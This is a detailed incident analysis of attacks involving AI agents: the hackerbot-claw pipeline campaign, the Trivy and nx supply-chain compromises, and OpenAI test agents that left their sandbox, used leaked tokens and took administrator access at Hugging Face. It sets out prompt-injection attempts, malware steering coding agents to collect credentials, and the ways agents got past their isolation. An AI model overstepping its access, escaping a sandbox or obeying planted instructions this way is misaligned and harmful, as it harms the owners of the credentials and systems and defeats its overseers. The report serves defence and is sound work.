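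The commands also produced output that was easy for a model to read. They printed separators between results, discarded error messages and cut some of the output to 30 or 40 lines. Shorter output helps a model, which can only take in a limited amount of text at once, whereas a thief's script would normally save everything. Clark concedes that well-made human scripts can have any one of these features, but he finds the combination convincing evidence of AI involvement.

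Later commands used the output of earlier ones. The database password, for instance, came from a file the intruder had just displayed. In the AWS stage, the intruder listed the stored secrets and requested one of them about 20 seconds later. Clark admits that a script could also do this if its author had written enough code to interpret the results.

Clark relies most on evidence from the database, where the intruder copied six tables. These resembled the tables of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, except that Langflow has no table called `credential`. Clark concludes that an agent guessed the name, because nothing on the bastion identified the application behind the database. But the intruder had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying that one. Since Clark also says that the intruder did reach a credential table, its name was probably on the list. An agent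 could have read it there, but so could a script that looks for promising names, so the episode is consistent with an agent but doesn't prove that one was involved.

### How strong the evidence is

Sysdig has a better case that an agent was involved in the Marimo intrusion than in the AWS one. Its AWS evidence was scripts and a record of requests, which give little indication of who decided on each step. In the Marimo intrusion, Sysdig had the commands in order, some of which depended on results from seconds before, so an agent quite probably ran the bastion stage.

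Clark makes the stronger claim that an agent carried out the actions after the initial break-in. Those actions lasted over an hour, and he has little evidence about the decisions made during most of that time. The 48-minute pause also looks like the kind of break that Sysdig associates with a human in control. An agent may have done everything, or a person may have searched the notebook server and then given the credentials to an agent.

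Sysdig tried a more direct test on 29 May, when an intruder broke into another Marimo server. Clark (2026), in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, reports that the intruder's software read an instruction planted in an error message and sent a request to the address it gave. A person would probably have ignored the message, but a simple program that visits every address it finds might also have sent the request. An instruction that takes some understanding to follow would be a better test.

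Text left in attack code is easier to find but less informative, because it shows only whether a person or a model wrote the code. Morin (2026), in *Security briefing*, describes attackers who got models to write attack code by pretending it was for a hacking competition. The name of the targeted flaw then turned up in places where a human programmer would have no reason to put it, such as passwords.

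Speed can even be evidence that a model didn't send the commands directly. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* records 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, or one every 2.5 milliseconds, in a later AWS intrusion linked to an AI attack tool. A language model can't read a result and write a new command that quickly, so ordinary code must have sent the burst, although an agent may have started it. Comparisons with human attackers are also uncertain. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that AI cut one lone attacker's work from weeks to 72 hours, but the weeks are an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

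The attacker's own files and logs are much better evidence. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the written instructions that the attacker gave the agents in the six-hour credential theft that Google investigated. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) could compare an operator's leaked logs for one attack with what happened to the victim. They also found attack tools that put sequential task numbers and words such as "pentest" in the names of things the tools created. These labels help identify a tool, but anyone can imitate them.

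A company that supplies the model may be able to see what the attacker asked it to do. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) recounts Anthropic's conclusion that people had to intervene at only four to six critical points in an espionage campaign that used its model. Sysdig could not see what the attackers asked the model to do in either intrusion.

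Even strong evidence that an AI agent took part in an attack does not establish how much of the attack it carried out. Sysdig described a June 2026 ransomware attack, by an attacker it calls JadePuffer, as a complete extortion operation with no human at the keyboard, but CyberScoop reported that the agent did not carry out every step.

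## hackerbot-claw, an AI agent that attacked build pipelines

Someone created the GitHub account hackerbot-claw on 20 February 2026. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Sysdig had to infer from traces that an AI agent took part in the cloud intrusions. The account then attacked the build pipelines of at least seven public projects, including projects of Microsoft, the monitoring company Datadog, and Aqua Security. Aqua Security's scanner, Trivy, looks for known flaws in software and runs inside thousands of other organisations' pipelines.

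*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March, but the account spent most of the first week on preparation. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the account tested its own automation, set up the website that would supply its malicious script, and copied its first target's repository on 27 February. Most of the attacks followed within 37 hours, and the last known one came on 2 March. GitHub later removed the account, but its activity log remained available. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) counts 16 pull requests, two issues (bug reports or requests) and eight comments across nine repositories in that log.

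### How a stranger's proposal ran with the project's token

In each attack, hackerbot-claw looked for a workflow that handled code or text from outsiders while the runner held the project's own token. In four of the seven projects, the workflow ran on `pull_request_target`, a trigger that gives a job access to the project's secrets. Thieves had used the same kind of weakness to compromise the nx package in August 2025.

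One of the four was awesome-go, a popular directory of software written in the Go programming language. Its workflow checked each proposed change with a program kept in the repository, but it ran the proposer's version of that program. hackerbot-claw added its own code to the checker. Sharma counts six attempts over 18 hours. The last two succeeded, and the final one sent the runner's token to an outside server.

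Trivy's workflow ran code from pull requests, although a comment in the workflow stated that it never did. Cohen points out that one of the workflow's steps came from a file in the directory it had just fetched, so the pull request's version of that file ran.

At Microsoft and Datadog, the attacker hid commands in branch and file names. Microsoft's workflow copied the name of the proposed branch (a separate line of development in a repository) into a command, and Datadog's copied in the names of changed files. GitHub inserts these names before the shell, the program that runs commands, reads the line, so the shell runs any command in a name as if the project had written it. Passing the name in an environment variable avoids this because the shell then treats it as data.

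Comments triggered both of these workflows, as well as one at akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. At akri and Datadog, any GitHub user could post the triggering comment, so a check on who was commenting would have protected both projects. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends that check, along with making tokens read-only by default and testing outside contributions separately from releases.

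The token determined what an intruder could do next. GitHub creates a separate token for each job. It works on only one repository and, according to Cohen, lasts about an hour. The token from awesome-go could change code and merge pull requests, although a quality check needs neither permission. Cohen could not determine whether the thief used it before it expired.

Trivy's workflow also held a personal access token, a credential that carries an account's permissions and usually lasts much longer. It belonged to aqua-bot, the account Aqua used for automation, and probably worked across all the company's public projects. Proulx (2026) found in *20 Days Later* that at least 33 workflows used it. Whoever stole it could push code, delete releases and publish new ones in several repositories for as long as Aqua left it valid.

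### How many of the attacks worked

Published counts of the compromised targets conflict, even within Sharma's article, which gives at least four of seven in one place, at least six in another and five of seven at the end. Cohen writes that four of six targets were compromised. The results for each project explain most of the difference.

| Project | Where the attacker put the commands or instructions | Did the attacker's code run? |
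|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Program that checks contributions | Yes, and it sent out a token |
| akri | Script that updates version numbers | Yes |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | File names | Yes |
| Trivy | Setup step of the workflow | Yes |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Branch name | Probably |
| RustPython | Branch name | Only a fragment |
| ambient-code | Instructions for an AI reviewer | No |

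The attacker's code certainly ran in four of the seven projects and probably in a fifth. Sharma considered it only likely that the code ran at Datadog, but Datadog has since confirmed it. At Microsoft, a step that should take milliseconds took 2 minutes 38 seconds, which would fit a download from the attacker's website, but Cohen regards that case as unconfirmed. At RustPython, the shell started to run the hidden command, but an encoding error stopped it before it could fetch anything.

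The count of five successes in seven repositories is therefore right if Microsoft counts as a success, and Sharma's six probably includes the fragment at RustPython. Cohen's list leaves out RustPython, which hackerbot-claw attacked the day before he published, so his count of four successes in six repositories matches the four certain cases. Neither count includes an eighth repository, Datadog's datadog-agent, to which hackerbot-claw sent only the two issues, both aimed at an AI agent.

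### Two thefts from Trivy

Trivy suffered the most damage, but hackerbot-claw's responsibility is least clear there. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes an earlier attack by another account, MegaGame10418. The account opened a pull request on Trivy at 00:18 UTC on 27 February, five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. It altered a workflow step and closed the request about a minute later. The altered step ran a script that searched the runner's memory for secrets and sent them to an outside address. The last transmission, at 00:27, probably contained aqua-bot's token.

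BoostSecurity's scanner flagged the weakness in Trivy's workflows on 29 November 2025, three months before anyone is known to have exploited it, so such a flaw can be found without an AI agent.

The blogger Robert relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs. Someone began misusing the token at 12:01 on 27 February, but hackerbot-claw did not open its own pull request on Trivy until 03:17 the next morning. Hackerbot-claw could have committed the first theft only if the same attacker ran both accounts. The maintainers initially believed that one attacker did, because the country, the token and the user agent (the label a program sends to identify itself) seemed to match.

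Aqua's later post-mortem is evidence against that view. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a site by the Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, quotes the post-mortem as finding that hackerbot-claw's user agent and behaviour differed from those in the other events. McCarthy therefore rates the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy as false.

Two attackers probably stole the same token through the same vulnerability, about 27 hours apart. The build log shows hackerbot-claw's script running in Trivy's pipeline at 03:28 on 28 February. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the stolen token to push a commit (a saved change to the code) that defaced Trivy's front page in hackerbot-claw's name. Proulx adds that aqua-bot created branches named with the same robot and lobster emojis that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere.

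The commit's author boasted of having revoked the token. Scheduled jobs that relied on the token failed from about 06:08 that morning until 1 March. Proulx takes this as a sign that Aqua was replacing the token, but the failures are equally consistent with the boast. Either way, the intrusion continued. At 00:14 on 1 March a script deleted Trivy's releases from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, and 13 minutes later someone renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place. If the old token had stopped working by then, the intruder must have had another credential.

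Cohen attributes all of this damage to hackerbot-claw and says it happened within 45 minutes on 28 February. According to the audit-log dates, which are better evidence, the damage happened over more than a day and a half.

### From the February theft to the TeamPCP attacks

On 19 March an intruder used Aqua's credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) treats this as a later stage of the February attack. According to Aqua, attackers took the privileged token in late February and kept their access because Aqua missed some credentials when it replaced them on 1 March.

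How the access survived is less certain. According to the vulnerability notice that Mondoo reproduces, Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so for a few days an intruder with one that still worked could have used it to read the new ones. The notice does not confirm that this happened, and Proulx, writing the day after the attack, called the way back in an open question. If ramimac is right about the two accounts, MegaGame10418's theft led to what followed, and hackerbot-claw may have had no part in it.

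The intruder began at 17:43 UTC by creating a version tag, v0.69.4. A tag is a name for a particular state of the code, and at Trivy a new version tag automatically started the release workflow. This tag pointed to a forged commit that carried a real maintainer's name. The commit replaced the standard step for fetching the code with a fake one that downloaded altered source files from a misspelt version of Aqua's web address. The pipeline then built the altered scanner and published it through Aqua's usual channels. Proulx argues that requiring signed commits for releases would have blocked this, because the forged commits were unsigned.

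The malicious scanner was available for about three hours, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, picked up the new version but was unaffected because it compiled Trivy from the source code in the repository, where the intruder had altered only the release instructions.

The intruder also attacked trivy-action, a ready-made step that more than 10,000 workflows use to run Trivy in other projects' pipelines. Someone with write access can change which commit a version tag points to, and the intruder pointed 76 of the 77 tags to malicious commits. For about 12 hours, any workflow that referred to the step by one of these tags ran the malicious code, even though the workflow itself had not changed. Workflows that instead referred to a clean commit by its hash, which identifies one exact version, kept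 running the old code.

The malicious code ran before the scan, which then finished normally, so users saw the usual results. On GitHub's runners, the code read secrets from memory. On companies' own runners, it searched more than 50 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. It also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service. When it could not reach its own server, it tried to upload the encrypted data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

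Aqua removed the malicious files that evening, but the intruder returned on 22 March, published two more poisoned versions of Trivy, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. The intruder also interfered with the response by deleting the online discussion of the February incident, and 47 accounts posted bland praise in the replacement thread within 12 seconds. Aqua says it has found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds separately, were affected.

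The attackers then used the stolen cloud keys. ramimac summarises Kudelski Security's investigation of one victim. The attackers first tested the victim's AWS keys with a standard tool for validating leaked secrets. They then listed users, programs and databases in all 29 AWS regions and examined 24 storage buckets. The victim had not been logging access to the files in its buckets, so it had a poor record of what the attackers read. The keys could be used to create new users, but the attackers did not leave a backdoor.

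The malware carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for attacking badly configured cloud systems, including Ray dashboards. Aqua warns that the label could be false but finds the attribution plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools. ramimac also links the group to attacks on the gateway program LiteLLM and many other projects, and reports that police arrested two alleged members in August 2026. It rates the claim that TeamPCP ran the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign as misleading, because the group and the campaign share infrastructure but nobody has shown that the same people were behind both.

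In the March attack, Aqua's own automation built and distributed the malicious scanner once the intruder had created the tag, so the intruder did not need an AI agent.

### Was hackerbot-claw autonomous?

Most of the evidence that hackerbot-claw acted autonomously comes from its account's profile. According to the profile, it used an index of 47 weakness patterns to find matching projects, checked them and tried an exploit. The profile also included a request for cryptocurrency donations, which gave the account's owner a reason to exaggerate, though Cohen found that nobody had sent any. BoostSecurity states that the attacker used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, but does not explain how it knows.

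Cohen tried to test the claim using timestamps. In one attack, 11 seconds passed between copying a repository and uploading the first change to it. As he says, the changes must have been ready in advance, and an ordinary script could have uploaded them. The retries are more informative. hackerbot-claw's first attempt at Datadog failed, and 18 minutes later it submitted a revised one that worked. At awesome-go, it went from code that merely ran to code that stole the token in 11 minutes. An agent could have made these corrections alone, but so could a person with a chatbot in the same time.

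Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and the strategy, while a language model wrote the attacks, opened pull requests and handled retries. His best evidence of a human is that a workflow in the account's own repository was started manually ten times, in four sessions at hours that would suit somebody in the Americas. This is not conclusive, because an agent can start a workflow in the same way. The attacker also softened its planted instructions after an AI reviewer refused them, which Cohen takes as another sign of a human, but language models reword text easily.

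Cohen nevertheless calls autonomous operation highly likely in his summary. He seems to mean only that the agent carried out the individual steps autonomously, a limit that headlines about an autonomous attacker omit. The evidence supports calling hackerbot-claw a directed agent, but how much its operator decided is unknown.

The operator's purpose is also unclear. ramimac calls hackerbot-claw an automated penetration-testing bot, one that breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. Some of its conduct fits this description, since it left only a harmless commit at Datadog and told Trivy's maintainers they were now safe. But professional testers get the owner's permission first, and the attacker could have demonstrated the flaw in awesome-go without sending a working token to an outside server.

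### Datadog's detector and its limits on the token

Datadog uses a language model system called BewAIre to read proposed code changes and flag malicious ones. It raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw opened its first pull request. The workflow had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert, and the attack failed only because the command contained a mistake. The revised attempt succeeded at 05:44, 18 minutes after the first alert. Datadog did not repair the workflow until 16:28, about 11 hours after the attack began. (Sharma gives nine hours and Cohen more than twelve.) The first alert came early enough to prevent the second attempt, but only if the workflow had been suspended automatically.

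Limited permissions contained the damage. The job legitimately updated files in the repository, so its token could write there, and the attacker used the token to create a branch. But Datadog's rules for all its repositories required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could create, move or delete version tags, and barred workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker therefore could not alter the code that users receive or move a tag, as intruders did at Trivy. Hamsen and colleagues also found that the job had no critical secrets to steal.

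It is harder to judge how well the detector would work elsewhere. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, and Hamsen and colleagues do not say how often BewAIre flags a harmless one. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce about 100 false alarms a week, which a large security team could probably check but a volunteer project could not.

### Agents that refused planted instructions

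Two hours after the first attack, hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection on another Datadog project, where an AI agent read new issues and assigned them to teams. One planted issue told the agent to label every open issue as reviewed by hackerbot-claw, and another told it to add hackerbot-claw to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The agent recognised both as manipulation and went on with its work. Obeying the second instruction would not have given the attacker any access, because the name to be added did not exist. Datadog also says the workflow could not reach sensitive secrets or create pull requests.

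The attack on ambient-code targeted an AI code reviewer, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions before it starts work, and this workflow loaded that file from hackerbot-claw's pull request. hackerbot-claw had replaced the file's contents with instructions to deface the front page, commit the change and post a false approval. The reviewer refused within 82 seconds and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, hackerbot-claw sent a version that presented the instructions as ordinary review policy, and the reviewer refused that too.

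Sharma, whose employer StepSecurity sells protection for build pipelines, calls this the only defence that held, but Datadog's branch rules also held. The ambient-code reviewer had a second safeguard. The workflow's token could change code, but the reviewer had only a few commands for reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so it could not have committed a change even if it had followed the instructions. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have misled a hurried maintainer.

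Four refusals are weak evidence that an agent is safe from prompt injection. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 per cent chance of getting at least one injection past Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate is 40.7 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5 and, after only ten attempts, 58.4 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If attempts were independent, a model with Opus 4.6's score would refuse four in a row about 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can make many more than four attempts, since opening an issue is free.

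Hamsen and colleagues therefore recommend building the workflow as though the model will sometimes follow malicious instructions. The agent should read outside text from a file, have access to only the files and tools its task needs, and run in a step without sensitive secrets. A later step should check its answer. In their example, an agent sorts pull requests into three categories and ordinary code rejects any answer other than the three category names, so an outsider who fools the agent can only make it choose the wrong category.

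### Agents with enough access to do harm

During the Trivy intrusion, someone published two poisoned versions of Trivy's extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor. Cohen blames hackerbot-claw, but the maintainer's timeline shows tampering with the extension's repository on 27 February, before hackerbot-claw reached Trivy. The poisoned versions looked for five AI coding agents on the developer's computer. If they found any, they started them in the background with their usual permission requests switched off.

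Its first version gave developers' AI agents a prompt of about 2,000 words, disguised as a legal investigation, with instructions to collect credentials and send them out through every channel the agents could find. In the second version, the instructions were to write the results to a file and upload it to a new repository in the developer's own GitHub account. On a network monitor, such an upload would look like normal work. Cohen found no public repositories with the name specified in the prompt, so there is no evidence that this version succeeded. Developers may not have installed it, or their agents may have refused.

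Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, got further in a red-team test (an attack that a company commissions on itself), in which an AI assistant copied internal repositories to an outside account. The copying required both access to private code and a way to send it out, so removing either would have stopped it.

In February 2026, a compromise of the open-source AI coding agent Cline affected its users. Cline's developers used another AI agent in their build pipeline to sort incoming issues. This agent had access to a command line, although it only needed to read each issue and choose a label. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could get it to run commands by putting instructions in an issue's title, which opened a route to the project's publishing credentials. On 17 February, about a week after Khan published the flaw, someone used a stolen token to release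 an unauthorised version of Cline's package, which installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it.

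## From the nx package theft to an AWS administrator account

Six months before the Cline compromise, attackers stole the publishing token of nx, a tool for building and testing JavaScript software. Nx is installed about six million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The attackers used the token to release malicious versions that searched developers' computers for secrets, partly by giving instructions to AI coding tools already installed there. An intruder then used one developer's stolen GitHub token to gain administrator rights over a company's AWS account in less than 72 hours.

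### How the attackers got the publishing token

On 21 August 2025 the nx team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. It copied each title into a command, so a stranger could hide a command in a title, as hackerbot-claw later did with branch names. Someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours later, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon. But it remained on some old branches, and a pull request to one of those could still start it. An attacker started it this way on 24 August, according to the project's advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces.

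The title check used no secrets, so the team had not understood how the flaw could expose any. But the check ran on `pull_request_target` and had a GitHub token that could write to the repository. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that GitHub made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left older ones such as nx unchanged. The attacker used the GitHub token to start the project's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent the npm token to an outside address.

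Rules protecting the main branch did not prevent the theft, because the attacker could run the publishing workflow with code from outside that branch. Giving the title check a read-only token would have stopped the theft, as would releasing the npm token only to jobs that ran the main branch's code.

On the evening of 26 August the attacker published 19 malicious versions of eight nx packages in about two hours. The registry removed most of them roughly four hours after the first release and the last two the next morning. These versions lacked provenance, a signed record of which pipeline built a package. The team could therefore tell they had not come from its own pipeline, but npm installs packages even without provenance.

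Some victims had no project that used nx but ran the malware just by opening the VS Code editor. They had an extension called Nx Console, which installed the latest version of nx to check its version number.

### What the malware took

An ordinary script that ran during installation did most of the stealing. It collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then posted them in a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. The attacker needed no server to receive the data, but anyone else could download it too. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked this way. Other developers may have run the malware without leaking anything, because it could upload data only if GitHub's command-line tool was installed and logged in.

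GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, and about half still worked when it tested them. GitHub soon took the repositories down, but this did not revoke the tokens inside them. More than 24 hours later, almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid, according to Wiz. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August about 5 per cent still worked.

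The attackers used the delay to make victims' private repositories public with stolen tokens, starting on 28 August. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. This second wave exposed far more than the first and required only working tokens and a simple script.

### How often the AI tools complied

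The malware also looked for three AI agents that developers use from the command line: Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission requests switched off and told it to list files that might be worth stealing. The malware then uploaded those files. These were steered agents, but the malware instructed them directly, so the attacker didn't have to leave instructions where an agent might read them.

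The results ended up in public repositories, so investigators could measure how well the AI search worked. GitGuardian and Wiz both found that it usually failed. GitGuardian found at least one AI tool on 33 per cent of the affected machines. Of 366 machines where the malware tried to use one, only 95, or 26 per cent, produced the requested list. Wiz found AI tools on about half of the victims' machines it examined and reports that the AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases.

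GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused, but judging by Wiz's breakdown, refusals were only part of the explanation. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because by default it works only inside the current project's folder. Some tools had run out of credit or had never been set up properly. Many others searched only nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

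The attacker rewrote the instructions several times during the two hours of releases. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) tested four versions. Claude always refused the first, which asked for cryptocurrency wallets and private keys, while Gemini always complied. Claude always complied with the second, which claimed to be part of an authorised security test. Wiz, however, found that this claim led to refusals on victims' machines. Wiz's evidence is stronger, because McCarty ran each version only a few times on one test computer. His counts of up to 408,000 files found are also a poor measure of danger, since the later instructions covered almost any text file.

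The AI search added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in more than 20,000 uploaded files, compared with over 2,000 verified secrets in the first wave as a whole. The agents ran as the same user as the malware, so they had no extra access. A longer conventional script could have searched the same folders and would not have refused. An agent can recognise an interesting file without an exact list of names, but that flexibility made this malware less reliable. Some of the secrets were for AWS and other cloud platforms, so a few could still have been very valuable.

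Later malware misused coding agents differently. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, which added a fake tool server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered harmless-looking tools that contained hidden instructions to read SSH keys and AWS credentials. Developers would start the agent themselves during normal work, so the malware did not have to. The article gives no figures for how often the assistants followed these instructions.

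### From a developer's token into the build pipeline

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an nx malware infection at an unnamed company. An employee opened a code editor with Nx Console installed, and the malware stole a GitHub personal access token. To protect the victim, Google gives only relative times, but the name of the repository that received the token matches the malware's final version, so the infection probably happened late on the evening of 26 August.

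| Time since infection | What happened | Access gained |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The malware published the developer's token, and an unknown group used it | The company's GitHub repositories |
| Two days | UNC6426 took secrets from the build pipeline | A GitHub service account |
| Three days | UNC6426 used the service account to request an AWS credential | A role for deploying software |
| Less than 72 hours | UNC6426 used that role to create another role | Full administrator rights in AWS |

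Google calls the intruder in the last three steps UNC6426 and treats it as separate from the unknown group that first used the token. Google does not explain how UNC6426 obtained the token, but anyone could have copied it from the public repository. UNC6426 later renamed the victim's repositories in the same style that the second-wave attackers used, so the groups may be connected, or one may have copied the other.

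UNC6426 used an existing tool, Nord Stream, which extracts secrets from build pipelines by running malicious jobs in them. A runner gives a job whatever secrets the repository's rules allow, whether the job came from the real developer or from somebody using the developer's token, and a malicious job can copy those secrets out. One of the secrets UNC6426 extracted was the credential for a GitHub service account, an account for software rather than a person.

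A narrower developer token would have made this step harder. Google Cloud recommends tokens that expire soon and work only on specific repositories. The company could also have required a second person's approval before a job received sensitive secrets. Revoking the leaked token on the first day would probably have kept UNC6426 out, unless the earlier group had already taken other credentials.

### Why it did not help to have no stored AWS key

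The company connected its GitHub pipeline to AWS through OIDC federation, so this route did not depend on a stored access key. AWS checks a job's signed identity against conditions the customer has set before giving the job a temporary credential.

UNC6426 used the service account and Nord Stream to follow the same procedure. The request came from the company's real pipeline, so its signature was valid. Federation had removed the need for a permanent key, but anyone who could run a suitable job could still get a temporary one. Google calls the trust between GitHub and AWS legitimate and blames the excessive permissions of the role behind it. Google doesn't publish the conditions AWS checked, so it is unclear whether narrower ones, such as accepting only jobs from a protected branch, would have blocked the intruder's job.

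The role was called `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates servers, databases and permissions from a template. Applications often need their own roles, which is a common reason to let a deployment role create them. This deployment role could also give a new role any permissions, including ones it didn't have itself. UNC6426 deployed a template whose only purpose was to create a role with full administrator rights.

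AWS requires anyone who deploys such a template to confirm that it may change permissions. This helps prevent accidents, but an intruder can simply confirm. The temporary credential's short life also gave little protection, because creating the role takes only a few minutes and the role remains after the credential expires.

The chain resembles the AWS intrusion that Sysdig analysed, in which a test key let the attacker rewrite a function that had an administrator role. In both cases the stolen credential lacked administrator rights, but it gave access to an automated identity that had them or could create them.

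Google Cloud recommends that deployment roles not have standing permission to create roles or attach policies to them. Someone who needs that permission could request it for a limited time, with a second person's approval. Google also suggests allowing the pipeline to update existing CloudFormation deployments but not create new ones. That would not be enough by itself, because an update can add a new role to an existing deployment if the pipeline still has permission to create roles.

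With administrator rights, UNC6426 read files in the company's storage buckets, decrypted application keys, and deleted production servers and databases. It also made all the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruder's access. Deployment pipelines rarely need to create administrator roles, so an alert when this one did might have prevented some of the damage.

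### What AI contributed to the AWS intrusion

Google's executive summary gives AI a larger role than its detailed account supports. According to the summary, the attackers used language models to automate the theft of credentials and to move from a developer's computer to control of the cloud. In the detailed account, the AI tool only tried to list files on the developer's computer. Google does not report that the intruder later used anything from the list.

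The malware's ordinary code collected the GitHub token that started the chain. UNC6426 then used an existing tool and normal functions of GitHub and AWS. It may have consulted a chatbot, but Google presents no evidence of this. The pace doesn't suggest an agent either, because people could do all of it by hand in three days. The intrusion would probably have succeeded in the same way if the developer had never installed an AI tool.

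### Publishing packages without a stored token

After the attack, nx stopped storing an npm token in its pipeline. It now publishes packages through OIDC federation, and a person must approve each release with a second login check. Strumpflohner also reports that the team must approve every pipeline run that an outside contributor starts.

A later attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, suggests that the human approval matters as much as removing the stored npm token. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's legitimate OIDC setup, according to Rapid7. They didn't need a stored token because they ran their own code on a runner and read the pipeline's identity token from the runner's memory.

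The TanStack attack also led to a second compromise of nx. Nx traces it to a contributor who installed packages in a repository about 80 minutes after the malicious TanStack versions appeared. The repository had a setting meant to refuse any version less than a week old, but attackers still stole the contributor's GitHub credential. On 18 May attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension with more than 2.2 million installs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this version stole credentials within seconds of a developer opening a project, and that its targets included AWS secrets and Claude Code's configuration files.

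## OpenAI's test agents and the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to some of its production systems. They started with leaked tokens, as the intruder in the nx case had started with one, but no criminal was directing them. The agents were supposed to be solving hacking exercises in an isolated environment at OpenAI. Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), in July, and OpenAI published its own, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August.

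The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it. OpenAI ran them without its usual cyber safeguards to find out the most its models could do. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. OpenAI had asked both models to attack practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they count as unprompted agents.

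### One credential for many test runs

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, and let the agents install packages from there. Many test and training runs logged in to it with the same credential.

OpenAI's timeline calls this a reader credential, but agents could also use it to write files. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already allowed this, so they did not have to exploit a flaw. If each run had been able to see only its own files, agents in other runs could not have read the notes.

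On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator's token. They then created their own administrator accounts. Giving each run a separate credential would probably not have prevented this, because the flaw would have worked with any valid credential. But separate credentials would have made it easier to identify the run responsible and cut off only that run.

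OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and stopped giving the shared credential to new runs. It started a rebuilt copy early the next morning. In the following days, the agents left their isolated environment through further flaws in Artifactory and used the service to coordinate with each other.

On 9 July the rebuilt service issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in, so they no longer needed the shared credential. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), JFrog warned in its notes on the later repair that several flaws could combine into a critical attack if the owner has turned on anonymous access, which is off by default. OpenAI's copy apparently had it on. The agents tried and failed to use these anonymous tokens to gain administrator rights, but four days later they found another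 route and stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens.

### Fourteen tokens in a public dataset

Agents at OpenAI had been using other people's leaked Hugging Face tokens since May. On 13 May, one agent used a leaked token to search the site for its missing file. On 26 May, others found six more and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion.

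On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the tokens' accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens where the other agents could read them. OpenAI does not say who leaked them. A token like this gives fairly modest access, since any customer can publish a dataset, but it let the agents publish under an existing customer's name without registering. Hugging Face could have prevented that by searching its public datasets for its own tokens and revoking any it found.

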